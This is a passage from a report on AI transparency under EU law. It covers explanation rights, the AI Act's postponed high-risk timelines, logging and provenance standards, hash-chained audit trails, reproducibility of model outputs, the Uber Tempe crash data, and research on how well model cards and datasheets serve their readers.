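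This is a sensible way to divide the work. CK receives an explanation she can use, and an authority or court can see the formula and the other customers' scores needed to check it. But this only works if the authority or court can understand what it receives, and the Vienna court had needed an expert even to decide what to ask for. The process is also slow. The CJEU does not decide the underlying dispute, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out, so the case went back to Vienna more than five years after the ruling that CK was trying to enforce.

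### When a person takes the decision

The right that CK relied on applies most clearly when no person takes the decision. It also covers some cases where a company buys a score from another firm. The law firm Arthur Cox points to the CJEU's 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA Holding*, under which a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. But if a bank employee weighs a score against other evidence and reaches her own conclusion, the applicant may have no such right.

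Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of these cases. It gives a person affected by a deployer's decision the right to obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

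An explanation for an affected person is about the decision, in which the system's output may be one element among several. Logs help only partly, because they can show that a bank employee opened the system's score at 10:14 and refused the loan at 10:15, but not how much the score influenced her. If she had no reason of her own, the honest explanation is that the bank followed the score, and the applicant will then want to know where the score came from. The bank may know little about that beyond what the provider put in the instructions for use. An affected person's understanding therefore depends on the overseer's, which depends partly on what the provider wrote.

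### When the duties apply

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the formal name of the omnibus, postponed them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I |
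| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 are among the postponed rules. According to the regulation's preamble, delays in preparing the technical standards and setting up national supervision and conformity assessment have made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Published accounts differ on when the EU adopted the regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, and dates the regulation 8 July. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

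The Act also exempts high-risk systems placed on the market before the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by the 2030 deadline even if their design stays the same. A private bank could therefore go on using a credit-scoring system released in 2027 for years without the law requiring its overseers to have any of the five abilities in Article 14(4).

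It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and on the wording alone it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also refers to the Act as a whole, and every system now in use counts as older. The better reading is probably that few people, if any, can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. CK's right under the GDPR does not depend on any of these dates.

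The Commission may also limit the duties for AI in some regulated products, including requirements for logging, information for deployers and human oversight. It may do so where the law on a product, such as a medical device, already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify those cases by August 2027.

### The divided standard

Providers will most easily show compliance by following *harmonised standards*. Once the EU cites a standard in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a system conforming to it meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management.

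In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still placed logging, transparency and human oversight together in Part 1 of the planned standard prEN 18229, with accuracy and robustness in Part 2. In March, CEN added a separate project to its programme, titled "Part 3: Transparency and human oversight", and its May draft of Part 1 covers only logging. By July, when Luxembourg's standards body issued its data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), logging, transparency and human oversight each had its own part. The German standards institute published CEN's draft on human oversight on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

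The division is roughly between the records a system keeps and the abilities its overseers need. If the EU cites the logging part first, a provider that follows it could claim the presumption of conformity for record-keeping under Article 12, but would still have to show that its system enables overseers to do the five things in Article 14(4).

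## Keeping logs and provenance records

Nobody can record an event after it has passed, so most of the work on a log happens before the system runs. Someone has to choose which events to record, decide what each entry contains and how entries refer to one another, protect the entries against alteration, and set how long to keep them. Someone should then test whether a person who did not build the system can reconstruct a past run from the log.

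Two unfinished standards cover much of this record-keeping. The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, contains the definition of traceability for Article 12 of the AI Act. It builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft of that standard on which national bodies voted between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical specification. The European standard fits that specification to the AI Act and supplies the mapping behind the presumption of conformity.

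ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), gives the comment period as twelve weeks, which would have ended in late August. The last step may be quick, since an AI standard can skip the final vote if the outcome of the comment period is positive, under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. The European catalogue still lists mid-2027 as the publication date for both, so the details below may change.

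### Choosing the events

CEN's European draft defines an event as a change of state or of a set of circumstances. Its examples include a new sensor reading, a drop in prediction accuracy, and a change in security status. According to a note, an event can also be an expected change that does not happen. Such events are easy to overlook because software normally writes a log entry when something occurs. For example, if a bank requires an employee to confirm every refusal within a day, someone has to program a timer that writes an entry when no confirmation arrives in time.

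The AI Act requires specific log entries for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which typically means recognising people at a distance by their faces. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, lists these entries: when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems choose which entries to log.

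The international draft bases the choice of what to log on risk and requires the provider to justify its criteria in the technical documentation. It groups the events that trigger a log entry into three categories: operation (a software error, an unusual input, a user's request), automated monitoring (signs of an attack, unwanted bias or drift), and human oversight. Logging frequency can also vary, for example by increasing during a cyberattack.

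According to the same draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. The European draft therefore includes a clause on continually reassessing what to log. A sensible time for this is after an incident, when investigators can say which missing entry would have helped them.

### The record of one loan application

According to the international draft, a log entry can contain the time, the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data themselves, and a severity level for filtering. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants who score at least 0.45, and its system scores an application at 0.38. An employee reviews the case and refuses the loan. The log might then contain two entries:

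| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 88102 | 88103 |
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:14:07 (UTC+1) | 14 March 2028, 10:15:02 (UTC+1) |
| Source | Credit model, version 4.2.1 | Employee 117 |
| Event type | Score | Human decision |
| Content | Score 0.38; threshold 0.45 | Loan refused |
| Refers to | Saved copy of application 20417 | Entry 88102 |

The entries answer four questions:

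- **What happened?** The model scored the application 0.07 below the threshold, and the bank refused the loan.
- **When?** The model produced the score at 10:14:07, and the refusal came 55 seconds later.
- **Which version?** Version 4.2.1 produced the score.
- **Who?** Employee 117 entered the refusal, whether or not she read the application first.

They leave three others open:

- **Why was the score 0.38?** The entries identify the data that went in, but not what each fact contributed.
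- **Was the refusal right?** The applicant might have repaid the loan. The bank will not find out, because it never lent her the money.
- **What would have changed it?** She needed another 0.07, but the entries give no indication of whether a higher income or a smaller loan would have supplied it.

Turning such a record into an explanation takes further work, which is possible only if the record contains the right fields. Entry 88102 refers to a saved copy of the application, so an engineer can rerun version 4.2.1 with a different income and see whether the score changes. If the entry referred to the customer's live file instead, the engineer would be testing the file's current contents, which may have changed.

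The recorded time needs to be precise enough for the event. Whole seconds are enough for a loan decision, but someone investigating a car crash may need hundredths of a second. Under the draft, entries should also follow the order of events where technically feasible, and readers should be able to determine the time zone. Without the time zone, a bank with servers in two countries could appear to have refused an application before scoring it.

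### Linking records across systems

The bank may have bought its model from one company and the applicant's payment history from another. To follow a reference from one organisation's records into another's, both must mean the same thing by it. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, is a common vocabulary for this purpose. Its data model, *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), describes the history of a thing with three kinds of element:

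- An **entity** is a physical, digital or conceptual thing, such as a file, a model version or a score.
- An **activity** takes place over a period of time and acts on or with entities, as a training run or a scoring does.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the word covers much more than AI agents.

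Seven core relations connect them. Applied to the loan, they look like this:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| *used* (activity, entity) | The scoring used the saved application. |
| *wasGeneratedBy* (entity, activity) | The scoring generated the score of 0.38. |
| *wasDerivedFrom* (entity, entity) | The score derives from the saved application. |
| *wasInformedBy* (activity, activity) | The employee's review used something that the scoring produced. |
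| *wasAssociatedWith* (activity, agent) | Employee 117 was responsible for the review. |
| *wasAttributedTo* (entity, agent) | The model is the work of the company that sold it. |
| *actedOnBehalfOf* (agent, agent) | Employee 117 acted for the bank. |

An investigator can follow these relations back from the refusal to a wrong payment history and the company that supplied it. She can also start from the wrong payment history and find every score that depended on it, including the scores of applicants who never complained.

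In PROV, an activity's outputs do not necessarily derive from everything it used. The scoring may have opened a file that had no effect on the score, so someone has to record each derivation explicitly. A recorded derivation still does not show how much the file affected the score.

In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) apply provenance methods to whole chains of systems, from a decision's inputs to its downstream effects. They argue that people usually lose sight of data once it crosses a technical or organisational boundary. A faulty sensor's reading may pass through a model, then a database, then another company's model, and cause disruption far from the sensor. Provenance records let investigators find which component to examine and which organisation is responsible for it.

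Developers can add code to each application to capture such records, which gives them control over the content but misses whatever they did not anticipate. Alternatively, the operating system or platform can record all data moving through it. This misses little, but the records can become extremely large and complex, and they don't cover what happens outside that platform. Singh and colleagues expect most organisations to need both methods, along with manual entries for matters that software cannot observe, such as an employee's intentions.

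The records can also prevent errors. For instance, if incoming data clearly come from a different source than the training data, a program can detect this from the provenance records and stop the model from processing the new data.

### Making alterations visible

Whoever keeps a record may have reasons to change it. Singh and colleagues point out that provenance records can establish who is responsible, which may have serious consequences, though they can also clear an organisation of blame. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that makes changes detectable, and provides a small open-source program to show that it works.

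The program relies on a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each log entry carries a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

Here *eᵢ* is the *i*-th entry, *hᵢ* its hash and *H* the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead.

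Suppose someone at the bank changes the score in entry 88102 from 0.38 to 0.48. An auditor who recomputes the hashes will find that the hash stored with that entry no longer matches. If the person replaces that hash too, the mismatch will appear at entry 88103 instead, because its hash was computed from the old one. To hide the change, they have to recompute every hash from entry 88102 to the end of the log.

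If he controls the whole file, he can do that in seconds. He can also delete the last hundred entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this is true only if a recent hash is stored where he cannot reach it. Their design also allows for digital signatures, storage that cannot be overwritten, and outside timestamping services, but the demonstration program has only the chain. A bank could make its log much more secure at little cost by sending the latest hash to its external auditor every night.

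None of this ensures that the entries are accurate. If a fault had caused the system to log 0.48 in the first place, the chain would preserve the wrong number, and if the system had logged nothing, the chain would contain no entry to preserve.

The proposal also puts human decisions into the same log as technical events. When someone approves a model, waives a control or vouches for a dataset's licence, an entry records who did it, why and within what limits. In the paper's invented example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could use the log to establish which model and prompt templates were in use that day and who had approved them. It would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to learn why the customer received that advice. Ojewale and colleagues write that an audit trail offers a verifiable sequence of events, "not causal explanation".

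A supplier that will not share its logs can give customers a signed reference to a log entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor can then check that the two companies' records are consistent without seeing the supplier's secrets.

### Deciding how long to keep records

The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. CEN's European draft bases the retention period on the kind of harm the system might do. The provider lists the hazardous situations it has identified and uses a table of *traceability levels* to see which additional requirements apply. If any of the harms is irreversible, the provider must set a retention period long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it.

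Discrimination in lending can take far longer than six months to detect. One refused loan looks like any other, and a pattern may be visible only after thousands of decisions. A bank that deletes its log entries after six months would meet the six-month minimum but lose the evidence.

The bank must also keep whatever the entries refer to. If it keeps the log for seven years but deletes old model versions after one year, most of entry 88102 will refer to something that no longer exists.

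Not every log should be kept forever. According to VDE, the international draft reserves long-term storage for logs with a regulatory or legal purpose. People may also be entitled to have their personal data deleted, which conflicts with keeping it in a log designed to expose deletions. A common solution is to store the personal data separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that the bank can delete the data without breaking the chain. The bank should add a random value to the data before hashing. Otherwise, someone could find an applicant's salary by hashing every plausible figure until one matched.

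### Testing whether a past run can be reconstructed

A simple way to test the records is to pick a past decision at random and give its entry number to a colleague who did not build the system. Using only the records, she has to identify the model version, the input, the settings and the person who took the decision, then rerun the model and compare the result with the stored one. The builders should not take part, because they would fill gaps from memory. This test would have exposed the problem in the release pipeline, where the field identifying the evaluated system was empty in all fourteen evidence records. She can also change an entry in a copy of the log to check whether the verification program detects it.

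A conventional credit model that returned 0.38 should do so again when rerun on the same input, but a language model may return different text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually draws one at random. To make the output more repeatable, engineers can store the *seed*, the number that starts the random sequence, or set the *temperature* to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token, though the output can still vary.

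The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher, and the rest of the model's output then builds on a different token.

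Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this variation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a large open-weight model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly.

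To come close to reproducing an output, an organisation needs to store:

- the exact model version, and the weights themselves if it has them;
- the full input as the model received it, including hidden instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and the results of any tools;
- the temperature, the other sampling settings and the seed;
- the versions of the software and hardware, and whether batch size affects the calculations;
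- the original output.

The output is the most important thing to log. A company that uses a model over the internet may be unable to reproduce an output later, because it may not know what hardware the model ran on and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time a customer complains. Without a stored output, nobody can prove what the customer read. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries to protect privacy, with references to fuller logs that have stricter access controls. The fuller logs are essential for outputs, because an investigator can use a hash to confirm that a screenshot shows the original text, but not to recover the text if nobody has a copy.

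A replay that gives a different answer can still be informative. The bank in the mortgage example could run the request a few hundred times to estimate how often its chatbot gives such bad advice.

### The crash in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel, ready in theory to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators recovered the following sequence from the vehicle's data:

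| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | The car continued at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other object | Nowhere (stationary) | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and other | Alternately nowhere and along the lane to the left | No change |
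| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible; a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The delay ended; an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
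| 0.02 | – | – | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Without the data, which no witness could have supplied, people might have concluded that the sensors missed a woman in the dark, when in fact they detected her more than five seconds before impact. A car travelling at 44 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so Herzberg was roughly 110 metres away at first detection. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 28 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds at full speed. Braking 2.6 seconds before impact could therefore have saved her, but at 1.2 seconds it was too late to stop.

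To understand this sequence, however, the investigators had to learn how Uber had designed the software. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions when predicting its path. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them apparently standing still. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. As with MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, the designers knew the reason, but the record of the run did not include it.

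The log also could not show whether Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving, would have prevented the crash. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on and varied how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations.

The operator knew almost none of what is in the table. She had no indication that the software kept changing its classification of an object ahead, and the alarm sounded only a fifth of a second before the impact. She could have watched the road, but video from a camera inside the car showed her looking down until about a second before the impact, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

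It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision had contributed to the crash. Some months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, leaving one person to watch both the road and the system. Watching an automated car that rarely needs help makes people inattentive, and Uber did too little to counter this. Its cameras recorded operators at work, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. If they had, they might have noticed in time that this operator often used her phone.

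### What the records cost

Logging can slow a system down and make it more complex, according to the international draft, but storing text records is seldom the main difficulty. Suppose the bank handles 10,000 applications a day and writes two entries of 2 kilobytes for each. That is 40 megabytes a day, or about 15 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. (Video and laser scans from a test car take up far more space.) Reading the entries is much harder. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 56 hours to read one day's log.

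Software has to filter the log before people read it. Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system to produce millions of records, and they call for tools that summarise them and flag anomalies. Someone must again choose which events to look for, and the tools will miss an anomaly that nobody thought to search for. Even a short extract may be too hard for its reader to understand, as Singh and colleagues note that provenance data quickly become too complex for non-specialists.

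The records also create risks. A log detailed enough to replay a conversation contains whatever the user typed, which may include details of her illnesses or debts. Every copy can be stolen, and holding it may create new legal duties for the organisation. Ojewale and colleagues therefore prefer metadata to raw text and want every inspection of the log to be logged too. But investigators often need the text. Keeping full text for a limited time under strict access, and metadata for longer, is a reasonable compromise where harm is likely to surface early, but it works badly where harm takes years to appear.

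Finally, logging can harm the people who work with the system. Entry 88103 shows that employee 117 spent less than a minute on a refusal. An auditor may want to know this, because staff who confirm every refusal in seconds are not really reviewing them. But a manager can use the same timestamps to rank employees by speed, and staff who know this have good reason to read less and confirm sooner. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers. Still, the crash in Tempe is a strong argument for some monitoring, at least where an inattentive overseer can get someone killed. It matters who sees the timings and for what purpose, so the bank could give them to the people who check its oversight and keep them out of performance reviews.

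## Writing documentation that its readers can use

Software writes logs automatically, but people have to write documentation, usually before they know who will read it or what for. Four kinds are common:

| Document | Subject | Usual writer | Intended readers | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | The people who assembled the data | Engineers deciding whether to use it, managers, auditors | Why and how they collected the data, whom it represents, consent, recommended uses, upkeep |
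| Model card | A trained model | The developer | Engineers choosing a model | Intended uses, test conditions and results, limitations |
| System card | A released AI system, including the safeguards around its model | The company releasing it | Customers, researchers, regulators | Capabilities, safety tests, known weaknesses |
| Instructions for use | A high-risk system under the AI Act | The provider | The deployer | The items required by Article 13, such as purpose, accuracy and known risks |

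Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, naming them after the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards a year later. System cards are newer, and some run to more than a hundred pages.

As Ojewale and colleagues point out, datasheets, model cards and system cards typically summarise a model or system as it was at one release. If a bank trains a model further on its own customer-service transcripts, the developer's card describes a model that the bank no longer uses, and the bank has to document the new one itself.

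### What the documents should cover

The current international list is ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), which CEN adopted without changes as EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025. It sorts the information an organisation might disclose into four levels:

- **Context:** labour practices, consumers' needs and effects on the environment.
- **System:** governance and risk management; intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, recommended uses and precluded uses; inputs and outputs, logging, human factors and configuration; testing, measurements during operation and comparison with alternatives.
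- **Model:** the processing it performs, its dependence on other models, how the developers built it, computational costs and the correctness of its results.
- **Dataset:** provenance, properties, biases and limitations, preparation and maintenance.

The standard provides a common vocabulary, and organisations decide what each reader needs. A planner checking a crew roster might need only two of the dozens of entries, functional limitations and precluded uses.

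Under the standard, transparency means that stakeholders "receive relevant information about the system". But a planner can receive a complete document and not find the line she needs, or understand that line and still publish a bad roster. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that a document is complete, that its readers understand it, and that they make better decisions as a result.

### Whether the documents are complete

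The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their *foundation models*, large models on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release.

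Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and it added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, but the two scores were based on different sets of questions.

Scores also varied widely around the average. The 13 companies fell into three groups, which scored around 75, 35 and 15, according to Stanford University (2025). Companies that sell to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on the part of the index that covers how companies build their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. One reason may be that business customers can demand documentation before they sign a contract.

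Many other developers share their models on the website Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found model cards for 67% of the models there. The median card had 238 words, which take about a minute to read.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a program to turn each model's published information into a standard inventory, then counted which fields it had been able to fill:

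| Field | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The zero is probably an artefact of the program. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a close reading of 18 popular cards, 12 of which had explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction rules may affect which fields appear, so the program may also have missed some limitations. The gaps between groups of models are more informative. The program found limitations for 49% of the models that linked to a research paper and named their datasets, but for only 7% of those that did neither.

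A completed field can also contain very little information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) grades 100 Hugging Face model cards by depth. More than 90% included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Many mentioned limitations and safety tests, but few described them in depth.

Some of the omissions are deliberate. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. What developers do report may also be too favourable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and the models' performance when others deployed them. A thorough card is not good evidence of a good model either. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) manually inspected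 500 cards and found only a weak correlation between a card's completeness and the model's performance.

### Whether readers find and grasp what they need

An impact assessment is a related document that sets out the risks and benefits of a particular use of AI. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a full impact assessment report with a short card that covered the same content in plainer language, in an experiment with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public.

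Each participant wrote two emails supporting or opposing an AI system, one using the card and one using the report. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car-park camera that reads number plates. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
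|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Every group wrote better emails in less time with the card, and the improvement of more than a point on a five-point scale is large. But the scorers rewarded emails that covered things like risks, benefits and mitigations, which the card presents under separate headings. A high score shows that the writer found the information and used it in an argument, but not that she reached the right conclusion. The researchers left the choice to her, so a well-argued case for a bad system could have earned full marks.

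Bogucka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, in which non-experts rated longer model cards as less understandable than a short one. But the short card slightly reduced their trust in the AI. The ratings measure only whether readers felt they understood the cards.

A model card can also let readers try the model. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2022 study as showing that interactive cards help users understand how a model behaves.

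### Whether readers decide better

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) describes an experiment in which Karen Boyd gave machine-learning engineers a realistic task and watched what they did with a datasheet. In the task, a chain of jewellery stores wants software that detects faces and then recognises repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". Boyd gave 23 engineers a sample of 171 photographs and about 25 minutes to plan, while thinking aloud, how they would use such data. She had chosen the photographs so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white.

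Eleven of the engineers, selected at random, also received a datasheet. It disclosed that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and that the people in them had not necessarily consented to their publication.

Seven of the 11 engineers with the datasheet raised an ethical problem while working, compared with four of the 12 without it. The groups were so small that, if datasheets made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. Boyd also ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were already on many people's minds.

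All 12 engineers without the datasheet named a problem when Boyd interviewed them afterwards, though five did so only when she asked directly about ethical or legal issues. They evidently knew that such problems existed. The datasheet seems to have reminded the engineers who had it of these problems while they were still planning, when changing course is easiest.

Ten of the 11 engineers read at least part of the datasheet, though Boyd had worried that nobody would. Three complained about its length and closed it, then came back when they had questions about the data. One engineer kept dismissing passages as irrelevant, then read in one answer that nobody had analysed how using the data might affect the people pictured, and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Writers who delete questions they cannot answer would remove this kind of warning.

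Documentation can also reassure people too much. Another engineer took the datasheet's existence as a sign that others had probably already discussed the concerns, but then read it critically.

It is harder to establish whether the datasheet improved decisions. The four engineers who considered replacing the photographs with a different dataset all had the datasheet. Replacing the photographs may well have been the best choice, but Boyd did not rank the decisions. Readers of the same datasheet can also react very differently. One engineer thought that harm to wrongly accused customers might be a reason not to use a model at all, while another preferred false alarms to missed thieves.

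Few controlled studies appear to compare readers who have such documents with readers who don't. Some of the best-known studies of documentation observe its writers instead. In *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), 16 participants worked on model cards, and half of the participants used a tool that prompted them. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 14 practitioners at one company answered the questions in a datasheet.

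A better experiment would use cases with a known right answer. Researchers could ask engineers to choose a model for a job from several options, one of which has a documented flaw that rules it out. They could then compare how many engineers choose the flawed model when they have its model card and when they don't.

### Rewriting a limitation for an overseer

According to Boyd's datasheet, each photograph is centred on a face. One engineer immediately saw a problem in this seemingly minor detail, because a store's security cameras often capture several people in one picture, and nobody poses for them. The model might do well on tests with photographs like those in the dataset but badly in the store.

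The engineer can respond by collecting pictures from the store's own cameras. If the store installs the system anyway, the guard who receives its alerts needs the same limitation in a different form:

- **Condition:** The camera picture shows more than one person, or the face is turned away, badly lit or partly covered.
- **Sign:** The outline that the system draws around the face includes part of someone else, or the picture is too poor for you to make out the person's features.
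- **Action:** Dismiss the alert and record "poor picture" as the reason. Do not approach the customer because of it. If the same camera produces three such alerts in a day, ask the manager to switch off matching for that camera.

The guard can apply this without knowing anything about training data. The provider has to supply the limitation, and the store has to add what the provider doesn't know, such as where the cameras hang and what the alerts look like. Someone also has to check the result, for instance by having staff walk past the cameras in pairs and counting the false matches, because the figure of three alerts a day is a guess until it is tested.

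The rewritten version is also incomplete, because it covers only one way the system can fail. A guard who relies on it may trust every clear picture of a single customer, even though the skewed training data could cause errors there too. Each serious limitation needs its own entry, but a list of thirty would be as useless to the guard as the datasheet, so the provider and the store have to choose the few limitations she is most likely to meet or that could do the most harm.

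### The case for long documents

People often complain that nobody reads long documentation. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a similar problem in American government. The law requires agencies to give a "concise general statement" of a new rule's basis and purpose, but a recent revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles, which changed one number, took three years and came with a 200-page preamble. Caputo argues that such requirements made individual decisions easier to review but, as they accumulated, made the government as a whole harder to understand.

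Still, few people need to read a long document from beginning to end. An auditor who suspects that a model performs badly on night-time pictures will look for the relevant test, which a short card would probably omit. After an accident, investigators may need a detail that seemed trivial when someone wrote it down. Even in the experiment by Bogucka and colleagues, 42% of the developers and compliance experts preferred the report to the card, and some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision.

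Long documents also allow comparison over time, if their writers keep the questions the same. When a provider reports different tests with each release, readers can't easily see what has got worse, just as the revised indicators make editions of the transparency index harder to compare. Providers can avoid this by keeping old tests alongside new ones and listing what has changed since the last version.

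An organisation can keep both kinds of document. The card by Bogucka and colleagues has a code that readers can scan to open the full report. Someone needs to be responsible for updating the short version whenever the full report changes, or the guard will follow advice about a system that the store has already replaced.

Caputo expects AI to make large records easier to use by letting courts and the public query them directly. An auditor could do the same with a long system card, if each answer cites the passage it relies on so she can check it. A guard with an alert on her screen has no time to query a document and needs the short entry in front of her.

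## Turning records into explanations of behaviour

The bank's log shows that the refused loan application scored 0.38, below the threshold of 0.45. Suppose the saved application lists an income of €42,000 and one missed payment. These records are all accurate, but very different models could have produced the same log entry. The table shows three, where *i* is income in thousands of euros and *m* is the number of missed payments. Each formula gives the *log-odds* of approval, which the model converts into a score between 0 and 1 using 1 / (1 + *e*^(−log-odds)).

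| Model | Score for the actual application | Score with income of 48 | Score with no missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 + 0.05*i* − 0.6*m* | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 − 0.6*m* (ignores income) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| −2.6 + 0.05*i* (ignores missed payments) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

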